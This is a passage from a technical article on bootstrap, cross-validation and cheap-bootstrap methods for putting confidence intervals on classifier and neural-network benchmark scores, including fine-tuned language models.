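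The bootstrap lacked a comparable result for a long time. O'Connell and Speiser have now proved that, under certain conditions, the average out-of-bag score also follows a normal distribution as the dataset grows. The distribution is centred on the expected out-of-bag score, which includes the pessimistic bias, and using the result still requires a good estimate of the variance.

### Intervals built for the bootstrap

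Efron and Tibshirani's 1997 paper includes a standard error for the out-of-bag estimate that needs no extra training. For each example i, it measures how much the estimate would change if that example had slightly more weight:

D_i = (2 + 1/(n − 1)) × (e_i − e)/n + Σ over replicates b of (N_ib − N̄_i) × q_b / B_i

SE = √( Σ D_i² )

Here e_i is the error rate on example i in the B_i replicates that left it out, and e is the average of all the e_i. N_ib is the number of copies of example i in bootstrap sample b, N̄_i is its average over replicates, and q_b is the number of test errors in replicate b divided by n. The first part of D_i reflects the example's effect as a test item. The second part reflects its effect as a training item, measured by whether replicates with more copies of the example made fewer errors.

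The factor of 2 is right, though it looks odd. Suppose training has no effect, so every model makes the same errors. Replicates that draw example i cannot be tested on it, which makes the second part equal to −(1 + 1/(n − 1)) × (e_i − e)/n. The two parts then sum to (e_i − e)/n, and the standard error becomes the textbook √(p(1 − p)/n).

The second part is a covariance estimated from B replicates, so it is noisy, and the formula sums the squares of n such estimates. With 1,000 emails and 50 replicates, the noise alone would push the estimated standard error to about 11 points, ten times the correct value. With 5,000 replicates the estimate would be about 1.6 points, and with 50,000 about 1.2. Efron and Tibshirani give an adjustment that subtracts this noise, but with few replicates the adjusted variance can be negative.

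Another approach is to bootstrap the whole evaluation. The researcher treats each bootstrap sample as a new dataset and recomputes her entire estimate on it. The spread of those estimates approximates how much the estimate would vary between datasets, unlike the spread of replicate scores.

Jiang, Varma and Simon did this in 2008 for classifiers of gene-expression data and called the method *bootstrap case cross-validation*. They draw R bootstrap samples and run leave-one-out cross-validation inside each. When they test on an example, they remove all its copies from the training set, so the classifier is never tested on an example it was trained on. The interval runs between percentiles of the R error rates. An optional correction shifts it by the difference between the average of these error rates and the ordinary leave-one-out error on the original data. The method takes about (0.632R +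 1) × n training runs, or 64,200 for 1,000 emails and 100 bootstrap samples.

Noma and colleagues (2021) proposed a *two-stage bootstrap* for medical prediction models. They draw R outer samples, use K inner samples from each to compute a complete bootstrap estimate such as .632+, and take percentiles of the R estimates. This takes (R + 1) × (K + 1) training runs, or 2,211 for 200 outer and 10 inner samples. Copies can leak here too if the code treats each row of the outer sample as a separate example, in which case about 47% of the inner test rows will have a duplicate in the inner training set.

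Their *location-shifted bootstrap* takes far less compute. It scores each bootstrap model on its own training sample, takes percentiles of these apparent errors, and shifts the interval to centre it on a corrected estimate. This works only if the apparent error varies about as much as the real error. A nearest-neighbour classifier has an apparent error of zero on every sample, so its interval would have zero width.

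*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reduces the computation needed to bootstrap a whole evaluation. Running only a few splits on each outer sample gives noisy estimates, whose spread exaggerates the spread between datasets. The method fits a random-effects model to separate the variance between outer samples from the variance between splits, much as a nested design separates training sets from seeds. According to O'Connell and Speiser, it includes the variance terms from training that simpler error bars omit, but still takes thousands of training runs to give a stable estimate.

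### Thirteen methods on nineteen data sources

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 methods for computing intervals like these, including five based on the bootstrap. They used 19 sources of tabular data, seven learning algorithms and eight loss functions. The main experiments took almost 136 years of processor time.

To measure coverage, they needed many independent datasets from each source. For most settings they drew 500 datasets, built an interval from each, and checked it against the true error, which they measured on 100,000 further examples. The datasets had between 100 and 10,000 examples. This took 5.1 million examples per source, and the only real dataset they found suitable was a physics simulation of Higgs boson collisions. They generated the data for the other sources themselves. For seven of these, they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on the rows of a real table and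 had it write new rows.

They first tried all 13 methods on linear or logistic regression (with and without a ridge penalty), decision trees and random forests. They kept a method only if its average coverage was no more than 10 points below 95% and the median width of its intervals was at most eight times the standard deviation of its point estimate. A perfect interval would be about four times as wide as that standard deviation.

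Four of the five bootstrap methods failed this screen: the out-of-bag standard error, the .632+ interval, the two-stage bootstrap and the location-shifted bootstrap. Bootstrap case cross-validation passed, with generally acceptable coverage on datasets of 100 examples, but Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues dropped it because other methods had equally good coverage and it would have taken more than 30,000 training runs for each dataset of 500 examples.

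These are the running times in seconds for a random forest, the slowest of the first four algorithms:

| Method | 100 examples | 500 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bag standard error, 100 replicates | 19 | 23 | 249 |
| .632+ interval, 100 replicates | 19 | 23 | 252 |
| Two-stage bootstrap, 200 outer and 10 inner samples | 406 | 473 | not run |
| Bootstrap case cross-validation, 100 samples | 1,141 | not run | not run |
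| Corrected resampled t, 25 splits | 4 | 5 | 60 |
| Conservative z, 10 pairs of halves, 5 splits each | 17 | 18 | 105 |
| Nested cross-validation, 3 repeats of 5 folds | 12 | 14 | 120 |

The result is evidence against the bootstrap intervals as people are likely to use them, but weaker evidence against the ideas behind them. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left out Efron and Tibshirani's noise adjustment because it sometimes gave negative values, and they ran at most 100 replicates on datasets with more than 500 examples. By the calculation above, that would make the out-of-bag intervals far too wide. They also ran the two-stage bootstrap with 200 outer samples, while Noma and colleagues recommend 1,000 or 2,000.

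Three methods did best, and all of them split without replacement. Nadeau and Bengio proposed two of them, the corrected resampled t interval and the *conservative z* interval, which compares results from two halves of the dataset. The third is *nested cross-validation*, by Bates and colleagues. It sets one fold aside, cross-validates on the rest, and compares that estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The average squared gap, minus the part due to the fold's small size, estimates how far cross-validation tends to be from the true error.

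For datasets of up to 100 examples, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend one of these:

- nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 repeats, which is 625 training runs
- conservative z with 25 pairs of halves and at least ten splits in each, which is 510 runs

For larger datasets, they recommend the corrected t interval with at least 25 random 90/10 splits. The conservative z interval, with ten pairs and five splits each, takes 105 runs. It is slightly wider, and its coverage is very slightly more accurate.

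### Centred in the wrong place

An interval of the right width can still miss the true error if it is centred on the wrong value. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues found this with a single split that trained on two thirds of the data. For decision trees and random forests, which were still improving with more data, the intervals covered the error of a model trained on the full dataset less often as the datasets grew, because sampling noise shrank faster than the extra error from training on fewer examples. Coverage stayed steady for the error of a model trained on two thirds of the data. Dietterich's 5 × 2 method, which trains on half the data, had the same problem. Its coverage for random forests started at 90% on small datasets and then dropped sharply.

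Out-of-bag scores are also pessimistic, so they should have a similar problem. On the learning curve used earlier, their bias with 1,000 emails was about 1.3 points, including the effect of repeats, and the standard error was about 1.1 points. Even if we knew that standard error exactly, a 95% interval would contain the true expected error only about 78% of the time.

The same reasoning limits the use of Nadeau and Bengio's correction on bootstrap replicates. With 63.2% of the examples for training and 36.8% for testing, the researcher's standard error becomes 2.4 × √(1/50 + 0.368/0.632) = 1.9 points. That is much better than 0.34, though probably too wide here, because part of the 2.4 comes from seeds. But the correction does not change the centre. In Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues' tests, the corrected t interval worked well only with 90/10 splits, not with 80/20 or 70/30. According to O'Connell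 and Speiser, the correction is exact only when the training terms satisfy a particular equation, and can otherwise be too large or too small.

Whether the target is the training procedure or one trained model matters less for intervals. *On The Smoothness of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators Of Classifier Performance* (Yousef, 2019) reports, as Efron and Tibshirani did, that bootstrap estimates barely track the error of the particular model. Yet the intervals from every method in Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues' study covered the model's own error about as often as the expected error, probably because sampling noise made them wide enough that the difference hardly mattered.

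### Where the best methods also fail

The average coverage figures leave out three of the 19 sources because every method did badly on them. All three were regression problems with extreme target values, strongly correlated features, or both. Capping the largest squared errors improved coverage considerably. A classification benchmark scored by accuracy has no such extreme losses, since each loss is 0 or 1.

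None of the 13 methods accounts for randomness in training, and even the best ones tended to do worse when training was random. Nested cross-validation had noticeably poor coverage for a small neural network that Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues retuned on each training set. They had reduced the method to three repeats to save compute, and almost all its standard errors for the network came from a built-in limit that replaces implausible values.

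The bootstrap can also fail when there are many features relative to examples. El Karoui and Purdom (2018), in *Can We Trust the Bootstrap in High-dimensions?*, studied linear regression where the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of examples. Resampling whole examples gave intervals for the coefficients that were far too wide, and resampling the residuals gave intervals that were too narrow. Resampling whole examples goes wrong because it leaves fewer distinct examples to fit. With 1,000 examples and 500 features, the original data has 500 more examples than features, but a bootstrap sample has only about 132 more distinct examples than features. With 700 features, a typical bootstrap sample has fewer distinct examples than features, so ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

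Their result is about coefficients rather than error rates, and methods that penalise large coefficients are less fragile. A 90/10 split without replacement also avoids most of the loss. The three recommended methods kept stable coverage on datasets of 500 examples with up to 6,400 features, for random forests and for logistic regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

Another possible source of noise, variation in the number of distinct examples per bootstrap sample, seems to have little effect on out-of-bag scores. Peng (2025), in *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*, compared the ordinary bootstrap with a scheme that draws until each sample holds exactly 63.2% of the examples, using ensembles of 100 trees on 12 datasets with 100 seeds. Of 57 comparisons of average results, six were significant at the 5% level, where about three would be expected by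 chance. One dataset did show a 21% smaller spread across seeds. Several differences that looked consistent over three seeds changed sign over 100, so a spread estimated from a handful of runs may be unreliable.

### How to check the coverage directly

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues published their data sources and code, so someone could test the bootstrap more fairly without starting over. The test could include Efron and Tibshirani's standard error with its noise adjustment and thousands of replicates, the corrected factor of √(1/B + 0.58), and a bootstrap of the whole evaluation with a random-effects model. It should check whether each interval covers the expected error with all n examples and whether it covers the expected out-of-bag error. If an interval covers only the out-of-bag error, its width is right but its centre is wrong, and the researcher could look for a better bias correction.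 If it covers neither, its width is probably wrong.

With 500 datasets per setting, the measured coverage of a good method would have a standard error of about one point, small enough to distinguish 90% coverage from 95%. Running that many datasets is feasible for small tabular models. For fine-tuned language models, a rougher version is possible with the review data that Eve and colleagues used. Fifty datasets with 50 replicates each would take 2,500 training runs, and the standard error of the measured coverage would be about three points. That is too large to separate two good methods, but the test would easily detect an interval that covers the true value 43% of the time.

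## Neural networks: missing examples and the cost of retraining

People who train neural networks have two objections to bootstrapping the training data. Networks usually improve with more data, and a bootstrap sample leaves out about 36.8% of the examples, so the researcher scores networks that are usually worse than one trained on the full dataset. Each replicate also requires a full training run, which can take days for a large network.

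### Ensembles of bootstrapped networks

Most of the evidence on the first objection comes from research on ensembles, groups of networks that predict by averaging their outputs. Averaging helps only if the networks make different mistakes. Researchers can make the networks differ by training each one on its own bootstrap sample, as random forests do with trees, or by changing only the random seed.

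In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) compared networks trained on the full dataset, each with its own initial weights and data order, with networks trained on bootstrap samples. The networks trained on the full dataset worked well together, and switching to bootstrap samples made the results worse. They explained that resampling helps when a method would otherwise produce the same model every time. A neural network can settle on many different solutions, so a new seed already provides variety, while a bootstrap sample reduces the number of distinct training examples.

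Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, measured the loss on seven combinations of network and task. They trained between 10 and 50 networks for each and formed ensembles from them. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Network and task | Ensemble, ordinary training data | Ensemble, bootstrap samples | Best single network, ordinary training data |
|---|---|---|---|
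| CNN-LSTM, film reviews | 87.2 | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 photographs | 93.8 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 94.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 79.3 | 77.1 | 74.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 79.8 |
| ResNet50, eye scans | 91.1 | 89.4 | 89.5 |

Bootstrapping lowered the ensemble's accuracy every time, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The drop was smallest on the film reviews, where the ordinary networks also trained on less than the full dataset because Hauptvogel and Igel held out a fifth of it to decide when to stop training.

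Missing examples may not fully explain why bootstrapping fails to improve deep ensembles. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit over simpler ensembles. They therefore questioned whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning.

### What this means for benchmark scores

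These studies tested whether bootstrapping makes a better predictor. A researcher who bootstraps to evaluate a procedure doesn't use the networks afterward, so a worse ensemble isn't a problem in itself. But the studies confirm that the average bootstrap score will be too low for networks. The table suggests a bias of up to about two points at these dataset sizes, although averaging many networks may hide part of the drop in each one's score.

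The bias did not change any rankings here. On CIFAR-10 the three networks kept their order, and their gaps changed by 0.2 points at most. On CIFAR-100 the Wide ResNet's lead over ResNet110 grew from 3.7 to 4.1 points. But these gaps are large, and a bias that differs by 0.4 points between two networks could reverse a lead of 0.2 points.

Nixon and colleagues' result is more troubling for estimating the spread of scores, because it suggests that resampling the data adds little variety beyond what seeds provide. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) objects that they tested only small ensembles on tasks with little noise, and judged the prediction for each input separately. The last point matters most for benchmarks, because judging predictions separately can't show whether a training set's effects on different items cancel out in the score. The ensemble results therefore don't settle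 how much the choice of training set affects a benchmark score.

### Random weights on every example

Donald Rubin's *Bayesian bootstrap* of 1981 is the random-weight variant that Jain and Bates used. Its weights are positive and add up to n, so no example is left out. To generate them, the researcher draws n numbers from an exponential distribution and divides each by their average. She then trains on all the examples and multiplies each one's loss by its weight:

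weighted loss = (1/n) × Σ w_i × (loss on example i)

Both kinds of weight have an average of 1 and a variance of almost exactly 1, so the two bootstraps usually give similar spreads. In the five-item test with a mean of 0.6, random weights would give the mean a variance of 0.040, compared with 0.048 for whole-number weights. This difference shrinks toward zero as the number of items grows.

The weights are still very uneven. About 10% of the examples get a weight below 0.1, about 5% get a weight above 3, and with 50,000 examples the largest weight is typically around 11. A weighted average over n emails is therefore about as noisy as a plain average over n/2, as in an ordinary bootstrap sample. So random weights don't reduce the pessimistic bias for a classifier that relies on averages.

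Neural networks may gain more from random weights, which Jain and Bates chose because they expected networks to fit the data better if no training example was missing. But the weights may have too little effect, because a network that trains until it labels every example correctly will fit the lightly weighted ones too, and may end up much as it would have without weights. This could be why the disagreement between Jain and Bates's training sets on CIFAR-10 was about twice as large with the ordinary bootstrap as with random weights. Their experiments don't show which method comes closer to the disagreement between freshly collected datasets.

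Random weighting uses every example for training, which leaves none for testing. A researcher with 1,000 emails therefore has to set some aside first, say 200, and put random weights on the other 800. If she tests all the networks on the same 200 emails, the spread of their scores will leave out much of the noise from sampling the test set. She can instead choose a new 200 in every replicate, which makes the method a form of repeated splitting with random weights added.

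A single training run can also produce predictions for many different weightings of the training examples. Shin, Cho and colleagues (*Neural Bootstrapper*, 2020) divide the examples into blocks and draw a new random weight for each block in every pass through the data. They multiply the features in the network's last layer by the same weights, so the network learns how its predictions should change with them. After training, the researcher can feed in any new set of weights and get the corresponding prediction. This produced 100 sets of predictions on the CIFAR-10 test images in 1.9 seconds. In a simulated regression task, the method's 95% bands contained the true values about 95% of the time, as did those from the ordinary bootstrap with 1,000 trained networks.

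For benchmarking, though, the method has a basic limitation because it modifies the network and trains it only once. The 100 predictions describe the modified network and share one seed, so they can't show how a different training run would have turned out.

### An interval from a handful of retrained networks

The usual bootstrap needs dozens of replicates because it uses their standard deviation as if it were exact. Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*, allows for the error in that standard deviation instead. Let s₀ be the estimate from the original data and s₁ to s_B the same estimate recomputed on B bootstrap samples. The *cheap bootstrap* interval is

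s₀ ± t_B × S, with S² = (1/B) × Σ (s_b − s₀)²

where t_B comes from Student's t distribution with B degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval it is 12.7 with one replicate, 2.57 with five and 2.23 with ten.

The interval is valid even with one replicate. Suppose the difference between s₀ and the true value is normally distributed with an unknown standard deviation σ. If the bootstrap works, the difference between s₁ and s₀ is normally distributed with the same σ, whatever the original data. The two errors are then nearly independent, and σ cancels in their ratio. This ratio follows a known distribution, so the researcher knows how many multiples of the observed gap between s₁ and s₀ she needs to cover the true value 95% of the time.

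The disadvantage of using so few replicates is a wide interval:

| Bootstrap replicates | Average half-width, in standard errors | Excess over a known standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.14 | 417% |
| 2 | 3.81 | 95% |
| 3 | 2.93 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.45 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.17 | 11% |
| 20 | 2.06 | 5% |

Lam tested the cheap bootstrap on 1,000 simulated samples of 100 numbers each, estimating a quantile. With two replicates, its 95% interval contained the true value 93% of the time, compared with 32% for intervals based on percentiles of the replicates and 67% for the usual standard-error method. With 50 replicates, the three methods reached 94%, 92% and 93%, respectively. *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) extends the approach to problems with many parameters and reports the same trade-off between the number of replicates and interval width. *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap*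 (2026) makes the coverage more accurate by adding a second layer of resampling, which requires more training runs.

For a neural network, the basic formula has two faults. The bootstrap scores are lower on average because of the missing examples, and S includes this drop as if it were noise. The original score s₀ also contains noise from its own seed. This noise enters every difference s_b − s₀, so the differences are no longer independent of the error in s₀.

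Lam gives a second version for estimates with noise from the computation as well as the data. It measures the spread around the replicates' own average:

s₀ ± t_(B−1) × S_M, where S_M is the ordinary standard deviation of s₁ to s_B

Suppose the researcher trains a network on all 1,000 emails and it scores 85.0% on 2,000 separate test emails. She then draws five bootstrap samples, trains a network on each with a new seed, and scores each network on a bootstrap sample of the test emails. The scores are 83.0, 85.1, 83.4, 82.3 and 84.2, with an average of 83.6 and a standard deviation of 1.08. The t value for four degrees of freedom is 2.78, so the interval is 85.0 ± 2.78 × 1.08, or 85.0 ± 3.0. The first formula would give ±4.4, because it counts the 1.4-point drop from 85.0 to 83.6 as noise.

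This interval answers both objections fairly well. It takes six training runs, and its centre is the score of the network trained on all the data, so the missing examples affect only the estimate of the width. The usual practice, reporting the average of the five bootstrap scores plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would have given 83.6 ± 0.9, which doesn't include the score of the full-data network.

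Without a separate test set, the researcher can run ten-fold cross-validation on her 1,000 emails and again on each of five bootstrap datasets, keeping all copies of an email in the same fold. This takes 60 training runs, compared with thousands for the methods that bootstrap a whole evaluation.

The cheap bootstrap depends on the same conditions as the ordinary one, plus some of its own:

- The theorem for the second version assumes that each estimate averages many noisy runs. With a single run per dataset, the noise from seeds has to be roughly normal already. If one run in twenty collapses, it isn't.
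- A small number of replicates can be close together by luck. With five replicates, the half-width in Lam's first version has a standard deviation of about a third of its average.
- Resampling the test items counts the coin-toss items twice, as adding the seed variance to a test-set bootstrap does, so the interval will be slightly too wide.

There is also little evidence for neural networks. Lam's second version covered the true value 93% to 94% of the time in a simulation of a queue, where each estimate averaged 50 runs. For ensembles of five networks, Lam reported only the widths of the intervals, which levelled off after about four replicates. No one has yet tested whether such intervals contain the true accuracy of an image classifier or a language model 95% of the time.

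### Subtracting the effect of the initial weights

*Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, which Lam wrote with Huang and Zhang, separates data variability from procedural variability by training a second network. The method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the data from random initial weights.
2. Train another network from the same initial weights on the same inputs, but replace every label with the average output of untrained networks, which is zero.
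3. Subtract the second network's prediction from the first's (and add back the average untrained output, if it isn't zero).

The method works because training a very wide network is mathematically close to fitting a linear model. The final prediction is the sum of a part that depends on the labels and a part that depends on the initial weights. The second network has no labels to learn from, so its output contains only the part due to the initial weights. Subtracting that output leaves the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble.

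This leaves only data variability, which the cheap bootstrap can measure. With one bootstrap sample, the researcher trains four networks, two on the original data and two on the sample. Huang, Lam and Zhang tested the cheap-bootstrap version on simulated regression problems with 128 to 1,024 examples and 2 to 16 inputs. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% to 100% of 100 repetitions, compared with 86% to 99% for a popular method based on dropout.

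The requirements are strict. Each hidden layer in these experiments had 32 neurons per training example, so 1,024 examples meant layers of 32,768 neurons. The theory also assumes that each training step uses the whole dataset, which removes the noise that data order adds to ordinary training. Huang, Lam and Zhang treat only regression and leave classification for later work. Each interval is for the prediction on a single input, whereas a benchmark score summarises thousands of predictions.

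Because the subtraction imitates an infinite ensemble, even a version for classifiers would estimate the ensemble's accuracy rather than a single network's. In Hauptvogel and Igel's experiments, ensembles beat the best single network by 0.6 to 4.8 points, so the two accuracies can be far apart.

### Estimating the effect of reweighting without retraining

An *influence function* measures how much a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If the examples had weights w_i, the best parameters would be approximately

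θ(w) ≈ θ − (1/n) × Σ (w_i − 1) × H⁻¹ g_i

After one training run, the researcher can insert any number of random weightings into this formula and compute a bootstrap distribution without training again. She can also skip the resampling. If I_i is the influence of example i on the score, the variance due to the training data is approximately

(1/n²) × Σ I_i²

Statisticians call this the infinitesimal jackknife. It uses the same idea as Efron and Tibshirani's standard error for the out-of-bag estimate, which infers each example's influence from replicates.

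The first formula is exact for an average and works well for logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum. Researchers often use BERT this way, keeping the network fixed and training only a logistic regression classifier on its 768 output features. With two classes, H is a 769 × 769 matrix, which a laptop can invert in well under a second.

For a whole network, H is too large to use. A model with 300 million parameters would need a matrix with 90 million billion entries. For very wide networks, Huang, Lam and Zhang derived an exact formula that replaces H with a matrix with one row and one column per training example. They advise against using it on large datasets, because 50,000 images would require a matrix with 2.5 billion entries.

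The formula also assumes that a retrained network would end up close to the original one. Jordan's experiment suggests that real networks do not behave this way, since changing a single weight by 0.1% before training altered the final network as much as a new seed did. The formula is also accurate only for small changes to the data, and a bootstrap sample leaves out more than a third of the training examples. Finally, accuracy jumps whenever a prediction flips, so the calculation needs a smooth measure such as log loss.

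Influence functions also don't measure the variability that comes from training randomness. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021), an early draft of their later work, estimated both this variability and the variability from the training data, in part with influence functions. Huang, Lam and Zhang have since added a note that some of the draft's assumptions, including that the two kinds of variability are uncorrelated, appear too restrictive in practice.

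Sluijterman and colleagues compromise by retraining each network only partially. If the researcher has M trained networks and repeats the last fraction r of each run, the total compute is M × (1 + r) full runs. She could try the same thing with bootstrap samples instead of simulated targets, but she would need a separate test set, because the saved networks have already trained on every example and no example would be truly out-of-bag.

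### Resampling a language model's data

Fine-tuning a language model starts from a *checkpoint*, the saved parameters of a model already pretrained on a large amount of text. Bootstrapping the fine-tuning data works as it does for any other classifier, except that every replicate normally starts from the same checkpoint, as in Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

The spread of scores therefore leaves out the variation between checkpoints. Suppose changing the fine-tuning data produces a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and repeating the pretraining adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 2 points. The full standard deviation is 2.5 points, but the bootstrap will give 1.5 however many replicates the developer runs.

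Often this is the right number. If two teams compare fine-tuning methods on a published checkpoint, their readers will download the same file, and its quirks will affect all their results. But a comparison such as Eve and colleagues' between BERT and XLM-RoBERTa only compares two particular checkpoints. To claim that one pretraining recipe is better than the other, researchers would need several checkpoints from each.

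Pretraining also weakens out-of-bag testing. Reviews and news articles are often public, so a checkpoint may have been pretrained on the examples that a bootstrap sample leaves out. The scores from all the replicates would then be too high, and their spread would not reveal the bias.

Developers usually test language models on benchmarks that are separate from the fine-tuning data, so they can use random weights without giving up any training examples. They multiply the loss on each fine-tuning example by its weight. Examples from the same document or author should share a weight, for the same reason that a bootstrap should resample them as a group.

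Pretraining data are harder to bootstrap. A bootstrap sample of documents would contain many exact copies, which developers normally try to remove because models tend to memorise repeated passages. Anyone with plenty of text doesn't need to resample it. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, so someone with 2 billion could split them into ten separate sets and pretrain a model on each. The spread of the ten models' scores would reflect the combined effect of new data and new seeds, without duplicates or bootstrap theory. Comparing it with the spread that Kim and colleagues got from new seeds alone would show how much the data add.

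Developers of the largest models can't do this, because they train once on most of the text they have. They could run the ten-model experiment at a smaller scale, but the spread might not be the same for the full-sized model.

### One run, five runs or fifty

A developer who can train only once should train on all the data and compute an error bar from the test items. That error bar is enough if she is going to deploy that network. Borrowing an estimate of training noise from another study is risky, because seed noise in fine-tuned models has ranged from a fraction of a point to several points. A second run on a bootstrap sample would hardly help. If the true standard error is 1.1 points, the cheap bootstrap with one replicate would give an interval of about ±11 points on average.

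With five runs, she can train one network on all the data and four on bootstrap samples, each with a new seed. Lam's second formula then gives an interval about 50% wider than it would be with unlimited replicates, or about ±3.2 points in the same example. She won't be able to tell whether the noise comes from the data or the seeds. She may also miss occasional failures, since a procedure that fails in 5% of runs has only a 23% chance of failing at least once in five. To compare two methods, she can train both on the same bootstrap samples and apply the formula to the differences between their scores. If the differences have a standard deviation of one point, only a lead of about three points or more will usually be distinguishable from noise.

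Fifty runs are more than she needs for a single interval, because its width hardly improves after about 20 replicates. She could divide the runs between two methods, or train two seeds on each of 25 bootstrap samples to separate training-data noise from training randomness. She could also repeat the hyperparameter search in some of the replicates, which a developer with five runs can rarely do. If she uses all fifty on one method, she has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 5%, and she can plot the scores to see whether a low average comes from a generally weak method or from a few failed runs.
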